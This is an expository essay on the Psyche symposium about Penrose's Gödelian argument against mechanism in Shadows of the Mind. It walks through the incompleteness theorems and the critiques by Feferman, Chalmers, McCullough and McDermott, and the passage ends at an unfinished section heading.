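# The Psyche symposium on Penrose's Shadows of the Mind and the logicians' critiques of his Gödelian argument

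## What did Penrose argue, and who answered him in Psyche?

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose, then Rouse Ball Professor of Mathematics at Oxford, argued that no computer could do everything a human mind does. In the first part he argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, two 1931 results in mathematical logic, that human mathematical understanding goes beyond computation. In the second part he looked for a physical process that no computer could simulate, and suggested that one might take place in microtubules, protein structures inside nerve cells. Nine reviewers answered him in the journal *Psyche* between April and October 1995, and he replied to all nine in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (January 1996).

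Penrose argued against mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine (in effect, a computer program with as much time and memory as it needs) lists exactly the theorems that idealised human mathematicians can prove. He set aside the fact that real mathematicians die, lose interest and make slips, because he was concerned with what mathematicians can establish in principle, given time to correct their mistakes.

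### Formal systems and Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose theorems a computer could list one after another. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding, multiplying and counting upwards. Let F be any formal system that contains at least this much arithmetic. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound for a given kind of statement if every statement of that kind that it proves is true. A system can be sound for one kind of statement but not another.

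The Π1 sentence, which Penrose calls a P-sentence, is the kind of statement that matters most for him. It states that a certain computation never halts. For example, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, looking for a number that is not the sum of three squares, stops at 7. If it looks instead for a number that is not the sum of four squares, it runs forever, because Lagrange proved that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The statement that this second search never halts is therefore a true Π1 sentence.

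If a computation halts, anyone can confirm it by running the program to the end, and basic arithmetic is enough to check the run line by line. F therefore proves every true statement that a particular computation halts. Running a program can't confirm that it never halts, however long one waits. But if F proved that a computation never halts when in fact it does, F would also prove that it halts, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent F is therefore sound for Π1 sentences, meaning that if it proves a computation never halts, the computation never does. The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), credits this observation to David Hilbert and points out that Penrose's case needs only this and one half of Gödel's first theorem.

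Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about proofs. He used this coding to build a Π1 sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence of F, which is equivalent to the statement that a search through all the proofs in F for a proof of G(F) never halts. Suppose that F is consistent and proves G(F). The search would then find the proof and halt, so G(F) would be false. But a consistent F proves no false Π1 sentence. So a consistent F does not prove G(F), the search never halts, and G(F) is true. Penrose uses this half of the first incompleteness theorem.

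The second theorem follows because the reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to be carried out in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved that F is consistent, it would prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. Hence no consistent F proves its own consistency. The converse of the conditional also holds, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent.

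Feferman's example shows why soundness must be qualified by the class of sentences it covers. The example adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom, and it is therefore sound for Π1 sentences. Yet it proves the false statement that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic eventually halts.

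### The computation C_k(k)

In the book Penrose starts from computations instead of axioms, using a version of the theorem that goes back to Turing. He numbers all the computations that act on a single whole number and writes C_q(n) for the q-th computation applied to n. One such computation searches for a number that is not the sum of n squares. It halts for n = 3 but not for n = 4.

Let A be a procedure for detecting computations that never halt. Given a pair (q, n), A halts only if C_q(n) never halts, so A is sound for Π1 sentences. If A runs forever, C_q(n) may or may not halt, so A may miss many computations that never halt.

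1. Run A on pairs of the form (n, n). Such a run depends on the one number n, so it is somewhere in the list, under some number k. For every n, A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
2. Set n equal to k. Then A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
3. Suppose this computation halts. Then A has halted on (k, k), and since A is sound, C_k(k) never halts. That contradicts the supposition.
4. So C_k(k) never halts. Neither does A(k, k), because it is the same computation, and A gives no verdict on a case where the answer is plain.

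Anyone with the program for A can work out k and write down C_k(k). But to know that C_k(k) never halts, they must also know that A is sound. If A were unsound, it might halt on (k, k). Then C_k(k) would halt too, and anyone who had trusted A would wrongly believe that C_k(k) never halts.

Formal systems and procedures like A are interchangeable. Given F, let A list the theorems of F and halt as soon as "C_q(n) never halts" appears. If F is consistent, this A is sound, so "C_k(k) never halts" is a true Π1 sentence that F cannot prove, just as G(F) is.

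### Conclusion G

Suppose next that A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that computations do not halt, and that they know A and know it to be sound. By the proof they know that C_k(k) never halts. A does not deliver that result, so A did not contain all their methods after all. On page 76 Penrose states the outcome, which he labels G: human mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. (The label has nothing to do with the Gödel sentence G(F).)

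G is weaker than the denial of mechanism. It rules out any algorithm that matches human mathematicians and that they can recognise as sound, but not every algorithm that matches them. To reject mechanism, Penrose needs the further premise that if some algorithm did match human mathematicians, they could know it was sound. Without that premise, a mechanist can accept the proof about C_k(k) and add that mathematicians will never discover that C_k(k) does not halt for the algorithm they in fact embody.

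In his reply, Penrose listed three ways to avoid his conclusion. Mathematicians might follow an unknowable algorithm, their understanding might be fundamentally unsound, or they might know the algorithm without knowing its role in their thinking. He granted that all three are logically possible but asked whether anyone could find them plausible.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the first of them quite plausible. Reviewing *Shadows of the Mind* for the American Mathematical Society, outside the *Psyche* symposium, Putnam (1995) imagined the program of an idealised mathematician's brain as a volume of code the size of the New York telephone book. Mathematicians could know that every rule they consciously rely on is sound, and the program could generate exactly those rules, yet nobody could tell from the code that it did. G and mechanism would then both be true, so G alone cannot be the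 refutation of mechanism that Penrose wanted, although the example proves nothing about real brains.

### From Lucas to *Shadows of the Mind*

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Ten years later, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J.R. Lucas (1961) went further and declared mechanism false. He argued that any machine proposed as a model of the mind corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove but a person can see is true. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence of its own.

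The argument is weakest in its claim that a person can "see" that G(F) is true, because the person must first be able to tell that F is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Putnam raised this problem with Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his paper.

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's version, and connected it to physics. His summary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (Penrose 1990) places the non-computational action in a gap in present physical theory. Many of the commentators there attacked the Gödelian part, and *Shadows of the Mind* is largely his answer to them. Chapter 2 contains the C_k(k) proof and replies to twenty numbered objections. In using the word "knowably", Penrose was more cautious than Lucas had been.

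In Chapter 3, Penrose tries to close the gap between G and the falsity of mechanism with two arguments. The first adds to G an argument that an algorithm no one could recognise as sound is too implausible to take seriously. The second comes late in the chapter, and much of it is a dialogue with a robot mathematician. The robot marks with a star the conclusions it holds with full certainty, which Penrose calls unassailable. In this second argument, the reasoner supposes "I am F", meaning that F captures all its methods of proof, and tries to derive a contradiction from that supposition, without first having to examine F and find it sound.

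Most of the reviewers missed the second argument, which is easy to overlook. In his reply, Penrose said he was very puzzled that only one of the nine had discussed what he considered the central new argument of the book. But he also admitted that this argument was not his real reason for rejecting mechanism. The simple form of the Gödel argument had persuaded him in 1952 or 1953, when he was a graduate student in geometry at Cambridge and sat in on a course of logic lectures. Until then his view had been close to what people now call strong AI.

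### The nine reviewers

Two of the reviewers wrote as scientists of the mind and brain. In *Can Physics Provide a Theory of Consciousness?*, Bernard Baars (1995) argued that all the evidence about consciousness is psychological and biological, and that calling for new physics was premature when ordinary research on consciousness had barely begun. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Relevant To Understanding Consciousness?*, the vision scientist Stanley Klein (1995) left Gödel aside and doubted that delicate quantum states could survive in warm, floppy nerve tissue or pass between neurons. He thought the metaphysics of quantum theory might still help explain subjective experience.

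Two more replies came from artificial intelligence and robotics. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, John McCarthy (1995) sketched how a program that reasons in logic could observe its own beliefs and intentions. He also complained that Penrose denied machines some kinds of reasoning he used himself, such as reasoning about theories in general. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Hans Moravec's (1995) review, is written as a sequel to the robot dialogue. In it, the robot gives Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence" and says that it can accept this truth but he cannot.

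In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) asked how a theorem of logic could show anything about physics. He reasoned that it could do so only if mathematicians displayed some outward behavior, such as typing answers to questions, that no computer could produce. But a person can take in only finitely many questions, so some program could store a reply for every possible course of the conversation and type exactly what Penrose would have typed.

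Penrose replied that observations of the solar system are finite too, and that on Maudlin's reasoning nobody could infer a physical law from them. He added that a table of stored replies grows exponentially, so Maudlin was allowing the computer far more storage than the person, and that whoever filled in the mathematical entries would already have to know the right answers. These are strong objections to building the table in practice, but they don't refute the logical point, because a finite list of correct answers is the output of some program whether or not anyone knows which one. Only an infinite range of questions can be non-computable, so Penrose has to speak of idealised mathematicians. Lucas had given much the same defence when David Boyer raised the finiteness objection in 1983. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that the issue is what a person could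 do, not the total of what that person actually does.

There was little disagreement about conclusion G itself. Maudlin called it "certainly correct". Penrose noted that none of the nine reviewers had disputed it, which is very nearly right. Baars said the argument troubled him because people solve formal problems by rough shortcuts and seldom follow an algorithm at all, but G can be true even so. The serious disagreement was about what Penrose built on G, and the remaining four reviewers concentrated on that. In April 1995, Daryl McCullough (1995) asked in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* whether anyone can be certain of being sound. Feferman checked the logic in May. In June, David Chalmers (1995) discussed the second argument in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, and he was the only reviewer to do so in detail. In October, Drew McDermott (1995) granted in *Penrose is Wrong* that G was correct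 and called it harmless to AI.

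## Does the first argument rule out a computational mind?

Feferman already thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible when he reviewed *Shadows of the Mind*, so he had no stake in Penrose being wrong. But he wrote that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen his conviction, and he expected readers who shared that conviction to feel the same. Much of his review corrects the logic of Chapter 2.

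### Two slips in the logic

One correction concerns omega-consistency, a stronger property than consistency. A system lacks it if it proves that some number has a certain property but also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it does not. Such a system may still be consistent, because no finite set of those theorems need yield a contradiction. Penrose wrote Ω(F) for the statement that F is omega-consistent, and he took it to be a Π1 sentence, like G(F).

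Ω(F) has a more complicated form than a Π1 sentence, which states that every number passes a mechanical check, for example that a given computation is still running after any number of steps. Ω(F) states that for every proof in F that some number has a property, there is a number n such that every proof in F fails to show that n lacks that property. That pattern ("for every", "there is", "for every") makes it a Π3 sentence. The difference matters because Penrose restricts his argument to Π1 sentences, for which consistency guarantees soundness. Penrose explained in his reply that he had wrongly believed Gödel's original sentence was equivalent to omega-consistency. In later printings he replaced Ω(F) with G(F).

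Penrose also wrote that if F is consistent, it stays consistent when G(F) becomes an extra axiom. Feferman refuted this by taking F to be the system described earlier, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

1. F is consistent, for the reason given earlier, so G(F) is true.
2. Add G(F) to F. Since G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, the enlarged system proves that F is consistent.
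3. F contains all of Peano arithmetic, so a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would be a contradiction in F. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, and so it proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. One of its axioms states the opposite. The enlarged system is inconsistent.

So adding a true sentence to a consistent system can make it inconsistent. This happens here because F's axiom is a false statement that a search halts. Feferman avoids the problem by requiring that F also be sound for statements that a computation halts. Adding G(F) then leaves the system consistent.

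Feferman thought that errors like these should make readers cautious, and he borrowed the phrase "slapdash scholarship" from Martin Davis, who had used it about Penrose's earlier book. But he judged that the errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's conclusions, and that the case up to the end of Chapter 3 would still hold once they were corrected. Penrose accepted all the technical corrections and regretted only that Feferman had not also criticised Chapter 3, most of which Penrose had worked out alone.

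### Feferman's deeper doubts

Penrose relies on Platonism to explain how mathematicians could know that F is sound. Platonism is the view that mathematical statements describe a reality that exists independently of anyone's thoughts. In his account, mathematicians understand what the axioms are about, see that they are true, and see that the rules preserve truth.

Feferman pointed to another route. Proof theorists can show that if one system is consistent, so is another, which helps when there is better reason to trust the first than the second. They have also found that fairly weak systems are enough for most everyday mathematics. All the mathematics that science uses appears to fit in a system whose consistency follows from that of Peano arithmetic. None of this requires belief in a realm of infinite sets. Even Gödel, the best-known Platonist among logicians, said in a 1933 lecture that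 the axioms of set theory presuppose "a kind of Platonism, which cannot satisfy any critical mind".

Penrose replied that he needed only the weakest Platonism, on which every Π1 sentence is definitely true or false, and few mathematicians would reject that. Feferman's point about infinite sets therefore does little to weaken the argument. His point about proof theory weakens it more, because it suggests that people often come to trust a system through piecemeal technical work rather than by grasping at a glance what it is about, and such work is not guaranteed to succeed for every sound system.

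*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further, arguing that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency if "consistency" is defined differently from how Gödel defined it. But Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the standard consistency statement or the Gödel sentence, and conclusion G requires only that the Gödel sentence be unprovable.

Feferman's last doubt was that Gödel himself, in his 1951 lecture, had concluded only that either no machine matches the human mind or some diophantine problems, which are questions about whole-number solutions of equations, are absolutely unsolvable. Suppose that some machine lists exactly the theorems that idealised mathematicians can prove, and that those theorems are all true. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, so the mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel could turn any such sentence into a diophantine problem, and this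 one would be beyond every humanly possible proof. He allowed that there might be such problems even if no machine matches the mind, so that "there are, strictly speaking, three alternatives". *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) quotes the passage in full.

Feferman also quoted the logician George Boolos, who thought it far from obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine. Penrose conceded that the loophole does not seem "at all out of the question" when it takes the form of an unsolvable diophantine problem. To reject mechanism, he therefore has to show that the loophole is much less plausible than it looks.

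### A sound system too complex to recognise

Chalmers argued that if a sound formal system F captured people's reasoning, then by Gödel's second theorem they would be unable to prove that F is consistent, even if someone showed them F. This is hardly surprising, since F might be as complicated as a human brain.

Penrose might argue that we know we are sound, and that if we also knew that F captured our reasoning, we would know that F was sound. Chalmers found it very implausible that we know F captures our reasoning. Perhaps neuroscientists could discover F by examining brains, but they would be relying on observations that F does not contain, and F plus those observations could prove G(F) without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if people could identify F by introspection, and there is no reason to think they could.

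The remaining option is to inspect F itself. In Section 3.3 of the book, Penrose treats F as a list of axioms and rules. He argues that anyone whose reasoning F captures can see that the axioms are true, and that mathematicians would surely not rely on rules they found "fundamentally dubious". True axioms and valid rules yield only truths, so they would know that F is sound, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

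Chalmers objected that F need not look like that. A program that simulates a brain takes in a statement and answers yes or no, and nothing in it need resemble an axiom. A lemma by the logician William Craig guarantees that some system of axioms and rules gives the same results, but its rules may be as complicated as the simulation. Mathematicians could be right to trust their ordinary reasoning and still not know whether one of those rules is valid.

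He suggested that the difficulty might appear only at the limit of human ability. A mathematician who trusts Peano arithmetic can add its Gödel sentence, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and continue into stages numbered by transfinite ordinals, which come after all the finite numbers. Feferman's review credits Turing with proving in 1939 that some sequence of this kind eventually reaches every true Π1 sentence. However, no algorithm can lay out all the stages in advance, and at some point people will not be able to tell whether the next step is legitimate. If F captures human reasoning, it should reach its limit at roughly that point, far beyond anything in everyday mathematics.

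### Penrose's case that such a system is improbable

Penrose replied that a sound but unrecognisable algorithm for human mathematics was "a very far-fetched possibility indeed", though he had never called it illogical. The first argument is therefore about whether such an algorithm is plausible, which depends on how it could have arisen.

Penrose first considered natural selection. The algorithm would have to settle questions that ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot, because mathematicians who trust ZF also accept its Gödel sentence. Our remote ancestors gained nothing from being able to settle such questions. Penrose thought it far more likely that selection had favoured a general capacity to understand, which later proved useful in mathematics. This is a reasonable account of how people came to do advanced mathematics, but it works just as well if the capacity is computational,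 so it doesn't support Penrose's further claim that the capacity is not.

The alternative was that engineers might build the algorithm. Penrose allowed that his robot mathematicians could develop through neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs and simulated surroundings, until nobody could follow how their finished brains worked. But he argued that the procedures for building them would still be knowable, since otherwise there would be no point in trying to do AI. From those procedures, he said, one could construct the formal system whose theorems are the robots' unassailable conclusions. This was his answer to critics who said that the program in a mathematician's head would be unimaginably complicated.

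Suppose he is right about the construction. The builders then have a complete description of F, but conclusion G concerns algorithms that people know to be *sound*, and a description does not supply that knowledge. Turing's work shows how much a description can leave unknown, because no general method can tell from a program's code whether it will ever halt. Chalmers's objection therefore applies to the robots as much as to people. To know that F is sound, the robots would have to reason that it must be sound because it contains all their unassailable conclusions, and Penrose's second argument depends on that inference.

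Penrose also had a simpler reply. He said that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", so their methods should all be knowable. But in Putnam's telephone-book example, people know all their rules and still cannot recognise the program that generates them.

### Mathematicians make mistakes

Chalmers was willing to assume that human reasoning is fundamentally sound despite its mistakes, but McDermott was not. He said that finding one mathematician who made a mistake is enough to show that mathematicians don't use a sound algorithm. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Percy Heawood published the flaw in it eleven years later.

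The four-colour theorem itself is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, partly with Kempe's ideas, as Penrose pointed out. Mathematicians' mistake was to accept a step in Kempe's proof, his claim that a certain way of recolouring a map always works. That claim is a false Π1 sentence, because a computer could test it on one map after another. Penrose's restriction to Π1 sentences therefore does not exclude mistakes of this kind.

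In the book, Penrose defended his argument by setting aside correctable slips and considering only the starred, unassailable conclusions. McDermott asked what the star corresponds to in real life. It can't be publication in a good journal, because journals print mistakes, or a hundred years without a correction, because some mistakes have lasted longer. He could not see how an informal standard could be guaranteed to be accurate. Penrose replied that no one could if the guarantee had to be computational, and added, "That's the whole point!" But this reply assumes that mathematicians have such a guarantee, which McDermott doubted.

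McDermott also attacked the idea that anyone who believes "my reasoning is F" must believe that F is sound. A running program is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next. Those rules describe the machine's states and don't limit what the program may assert about anything else. He imagined a program that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". The rules describing it are consistent, because they never place the computer in two states at once. If someone showed him a program listing and told him it was his own mind, he would have no reason to think that all its conclusions were true.

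Penrose can avoid part of this objection by ignoring the program's states and considering only the list of conclusions it marks with a star. That list, together with everything that follows from it, is a formal system in the ordinary sense. But recognising the list as one's own does not mean it is free of error, since people can stand by each of their conclusions and still expect a mistake somewhere among them.

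### Filtering out the errors

Penrose also tried to deal with errors directly. If the robots' mistakes come partly from chance, one could simulate every possible robot in every possible environment and let them vote. Since errors in starred conclusions should be rare and independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. But with infinitely many possible conclusions, the majority might still be wrong about a few. Penrose therefore argued that only finitely many conclusions need checking. McDermott called this argument "quite ingenious" and reconstructed it as follows.

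1. Let Q be any procedure for answering questions of the form "Does this program halt on this input?" It may use random bits and may change its mind. Suppose that for questions up to any given length c, there is a waiting time after which the answers that survive are always right. For a question of length 100, mathematicians might have 500 years to find an answer and another 500 to look for a mistake in it.
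2. Write a program that puts every question up to length c to Q, waits, and keeps the surviving answers. It then lists everything that follows logically from them. Given the code of some program as input, it halts if "this program never halts on its own code" appears in the list. The surviving answers are all true, so it halts only when that statement is true.
3. Increasing c hardly makes this program longer, because c appears in it only as a number. For a large enough c, the question of whether the program halts on its own code is therefore short enough to be one of the questions that it puts to Q.
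4. By the same reasoning as for C_k(k), the program never halts on its own code. Q cannot have settled that question, because the answer "never halts" would have entered the list and made the program halt.

McDermott accepted every step of the proof, agreeing that any reliable Q must miss at least one truth and that only a finite number of answers have to be free of error. But Penrose also needs human mathematicians to see the truth that Q misses, and McDermott argued that this is where the argument fails. To write the missing sentence down, they would need the code for Q. A disc containing a computerised Gauss would not be enough, because Q would have to simulate a whole community of mathematicians and much of the world around them. To believe the sentence, they would also have to know that Q is reliable for every possible run of random bits, and McDermott could not imagine how anyone would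 prove that.

Penrose complained that McDermott had digressed and left his main point unanswered. He said that if errors are what saves the computational view, a "conspiracy" must prevent every computable safeguard from removing the errors from a merely finite set. But the computational view doesn't require a conspiracy. McDermott had observed that for any given length, some program contains a table of all the right answers, so a working filter exists. The safeguards might even succeed. Penrose gets his contradiction only if the robots are also certain that they have succeeded, and they can't get that certainty just from the set being finite.

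### The ideal standard

Penrose's more general reply was that errors are irrelevant, because mathematicians can correct them against an impersonal standard. He admitted that it might seem "not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be computational even though their ideal is not, but he asked how mere computers could strive for an ideal that lies beyond computation.

A very simple program can, by correcting its errors, approach a standard that no program can meet outright. It lists every computation as one that never halts, runs them all in parallel, and removes any that halts. It makes countless mistakes but eventually corrects each one. The entries it never removes correspond exactly to the true Π1 sentences, and no formal system proves all of those without also proving false ones. Unlike a mathematician, the program offers no proofs, and it cannot determine which of its entries are final.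 But the example still answers Penrose's question as he put it, because it shows that having correctable errors and a non-computable ideal is not evidence of a non-computational mind.

Fallibility does not offer a complete escape from Gödel. *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) extends the incompleteness theorems to reasoners that are "stably" consistent, which roughly means consistent in the claims they never take back. It treats a realistic mathematician as at best consistent in this sense. Chalmers, too, declined to rest his case on human error. He wrote that if Penrose's argument failed only because people make errors, they would owe part of their skill in arithmetic to being unsound, which he found hard to believe.

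Penrose also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding would come crashing to the ground". Feferman's results suggest otherwise. If the mathematics that science uses needs little more than Peano arithmetic, an inconsistency in the higher parts of set theory would not undermine physics or engineering. The inconsistency would have to be in arithmetic itself to do the damage Penrose feared.

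### The talking robot

In Penrose's dialogue, the robot learns that it cannot attribute its unassailable conclusions to its own procedures, decides that they must come from God, and goes mad. McDermott thought it would be less traumatic for the robot to admit that it occasionally makes mistakes. He also found it odd that Penrose, who believed that computers understand nothing, had imagined one that follows every nuance of a difficult conversation. Penrose replied that the robot's abilities were part of the assumption he was trying to refute. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could ever manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue".

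That belief has turned out to be wrong. Scott Aaronson's *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) credits current AI systems with "true conversational intelligence", and they can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people. They also prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. In December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently. The proof checker Lean has verified both. Lean has also verified an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts at 60,000 pages. Logicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so computers now settle famous questions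 of the kind Penrose chose for his argument. But the argument always allowed that a computer might prove any particular theorem. Each of these proofs is a derivation in the formal system that Lean checks, and that system, if it is consistent, has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Penrose claimed that no single program could match everything idealised mathematicians can prove, and no finite number of theorems can show whether one does.

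## Can a reasoner be certain of its own soundness?

Penrose's first argument required mathematicians to recognise F as sound, and he could not show that they would. In his second argument, he tries to avoid that step by supposing that F describes the person doing the reasoning.

### Supposing that I am F

Chalmers reduced the argument to seven steps. In his version, "sound" covers every kind of statement and not just Π1 sentences.

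1. Suppose that I am F, and consider what I can know on that supposition.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an added assumption. F′ is also sound, because adding a true statement to a system that proves only truths gives another system that proves only truths.
3. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I now amount to F′, since I am F together with the knowledge that I am F.
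6. I have just seen that G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it. This is a contradiction, so I am not F after all.
7. F could have been any formal system, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Penrose needs F′, the system formed by adding the supposition "I am F" to F, to reach a contradiction. Someone who supposes "I am F" can conclude that G(F) is true, but only by using that supposition, which F itself may not contain. As McCullough noted, people might learn from experience which system describes them, and F might not include that knowledge. This would not be a contradiction, because a larger system can prove the Gödel sentence of a smaller one. Penrose therefore uses the Gödel sentence of F′ instead of that of F.

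This argument does not require anyone to examine F, because F's soundness follows from the reasoner's soundness and the supposition that the reasoner and F coincide. Chalmers's main criticism of the first argument, that F might be too complicated for anyone to check, therefore does not apply. He wrote that "no knockdown refutation immediately presents itself" and thought that supporters of AI should take this version more seriously than any earlier one.

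Most reviewers missed the argument about F′ because Penrose mixed it in with the procedures by which robots might have evolved, and summarised it only in the dialogue with the robot. McDermott discussed the dialogue but not F′, and the argument he rejected as fallacious was a simpler one from early in Chapter 3. McCullough mentioned F′ in a paragraph on "loose ends", but then went back to arguing about F. That left Chalmers to address the argument, and he worked out his main objection in discussions with McCullough.

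### Gödel's theorem without computers

McCullough pointed out that Penrose must assume both that human mathematical reasoning is sound and that mathematicians regard its soundness as unassailable in its own right. He doubted the second assumption and supported his doubt by asking what would happen if human reasoning were *not* computable.

Let T be any collection of statements that includes everything that follows logically from it, whether or not a program could list T. McCullough showed that Gödel's construction still works if T meets two conditions. T must be able to code its own formulas as numbers and define operations on them, such as substituting a number into a formula. It must also have a formula P(x) meaning "x is the code of a theorem of T". One can then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when G is not a theorem of T. As with G(F), if T is sound, it cannot prove G, so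 G is true.

If a computer can list T, and T contains basic arithmetic, the formula P(x) always exists, because arithmetic can describe a search through the list. For other theories it may or may not exist. McCullough's example is a theory he calls ZFC+, whose axioms are the usual axioms of set theory together with every true statement of arithmetic. No program can list its theorems. But set theory can define what it means for a statement of arithmetic to be true, so ZFC+ can define its own theorems, and there is a truth it cannot prove. (That truth must be about sets, since ZFC+ already has every truth about numbers as an axiom.)

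The best-known non-computable theory, the set of all true statements of arithmetic, does escape Gödel's theorem. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines that set. McCullough thought this one exception had led even experts to believe that Gödel's theorem applies only to computable theories.

He then applied the result to people. Penrose expects a future physics to explain the brain, and a physical theory is a mathematical one. So it should be possible to write a formula, computable or not, that holds of exactly the statements an idealised human brain would find unassailable. From that formula one can build a sentence that people do not find unassailable, but that is true if human reasoning is consistent. If people were also certain of their own soundness, they would have to accept the sentence, which would make it false.

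McCullough concluded that either people cannot be certain of their own soundness or no mathematical theory can describe the brain. The second option places the mind beyond science, a view Penrose rejects. McCullough's reasoning assumes that the new theory can be expressed in the same language as the statements people find unassailable, and Penrose's reply depends on restricting that language.

### Will the "no" light flash?

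McCullough used a thought experiment to show that certainty about oneself can cause trouble without any mathematics. A subject has two buttons, marked "yes" and "no", and has promised to answer truthfully. The experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either button would give a false answer, so the subject can push neither, despite knowing that the correct answer is "no".

There is no paradox here, because the subject can know something without expressing it. So McCullough replaced the buttons with probes that read beliefs from the brain. A "yes" light flashes when the subject believes the answer to a question is "yes", and a "no" light when the subject believes it is "no". The question is now "Will the 'no' light flash?"

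If the subject believes "no", the "no" light flashes, which makes the belief false. If the subject believes "yes", only the "yes" light flashes, and that belief is false too. A subject whose beliefs are all true therefore believes neither answer, so the "no" light stays dark and the correct answer is "no".

The subject can follow this reasoning too. If he is also certain that all of his beliefs are true, he concludes that the light will not flash, and at that moment it flashes. His certainty that he was sound has led him to a false belief, so he is unsound. Thinking harder would not have helped, and the result is the same whether or not a computer could simulate his brain. Someone watching from the next room can easily give the correct answer.

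McCullough also explained how a careful mathematician could run into the same problem. Suppose she extends Peano arithmetic by adding one Gödel sentence after another, as in Chalmers's criticism of the first argument. Each addition looks safe. But if she writes down all of her reasoning as a single theory, including her practice of accepting the Gödel sentence of any theory she trusts, that theory proves its own Gödel sentence and is inconsistent. To avoid this, she has to leave out some of her reasoning.

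McCullough said he was more relaxed than Penrose about the possibility that his own reasoning might be unsound. In McCullough's view, Penrose's refusal to consider that possibility shows only that nobody could convince Penrose that his reasoning is computable.

### Chalmers's paradox

Chalmers turned these ideas into a proof, which McCullough had suggested to him and which adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb. Let B(A) mean that a certain system believes the statement A. The system may be a person or a machine, and it knows at least Peano arithmetic. Chalmers made four assumptions about what it can assert with full certainty:

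- If the system can assert A, it can also assert B(A).
- It asserts that if it believes A₁ and believes "if A₁ then A₂", it believes A₂. In other words, it knows that it can use the rule of inference called modus ponens.
- It asserts that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It asserts ¬B(false), meaning that it does not believe a contradiction.

The proof needs a sentence that is equivalent to the system's not believing it. Peano arithmetic can define a function, diag, that takes the code of any formula C(x) and gives the code of the sentence obtained by substituting that code for x. Applying this to the formula ¬B(diag(x)) produces a sentence G for which the system can prove G ↔ ¬B(G). (The *Psyche* archive's copy of Chalmers's review prints this with a one-way arrow, but the proof uses both directions, and the copy on his own site has them.)

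1. The system asserts G → ¬B(G), and so it can assert that it believes this conditional. Since it knows that it can use modus ponens, it asserts B(G) → B(¬B(G)).
2. It also asserts B(G) → B(B(G)), because it knows what it believes.
3. To believe both B(G) and ¬B(G) is to believe a contradiction. The system therefore asserts B(G) → B(false).
4. But it asserts ¬B(false). So it asserts ¬B(G).
5. By the other half of the equivalence, ¬B(G) → G, it asserts G.
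6. It can assert that it believes whatever it asserts, so it asserts B(G).
7. By the conditional in step 3, it asserts B(false). It has already asserted ¬B(false), so it is inconsistent.

If B(A) means "F proves A", the first three assumptions are standard facts about provability and the argument is a proof of Gödel's second theorem. Chalmers's version is more general because B need not correspond to any program. It uses neither computability nor the supposition "I am F".

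A proof by contradiction can refute a supposition only if the remaining premises are consistent with one another. Penrose derived a contradiction from "I am F" and the premise that he knows he is sound, and he rejected "I am F". Chalmers derived a contradiction without "I am F", so he thought Penrose had "pointed to a false culprit". He allowed that one could keep the premise about knowing one's own soundness and reject one of the other three assumptions in his proof, but they seemed to him quite straightforward, and he noted that Penrose relies on similar ones throughout. He concluded that people are perhaps sound but cannot know it unassailably.

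### "If I am F"

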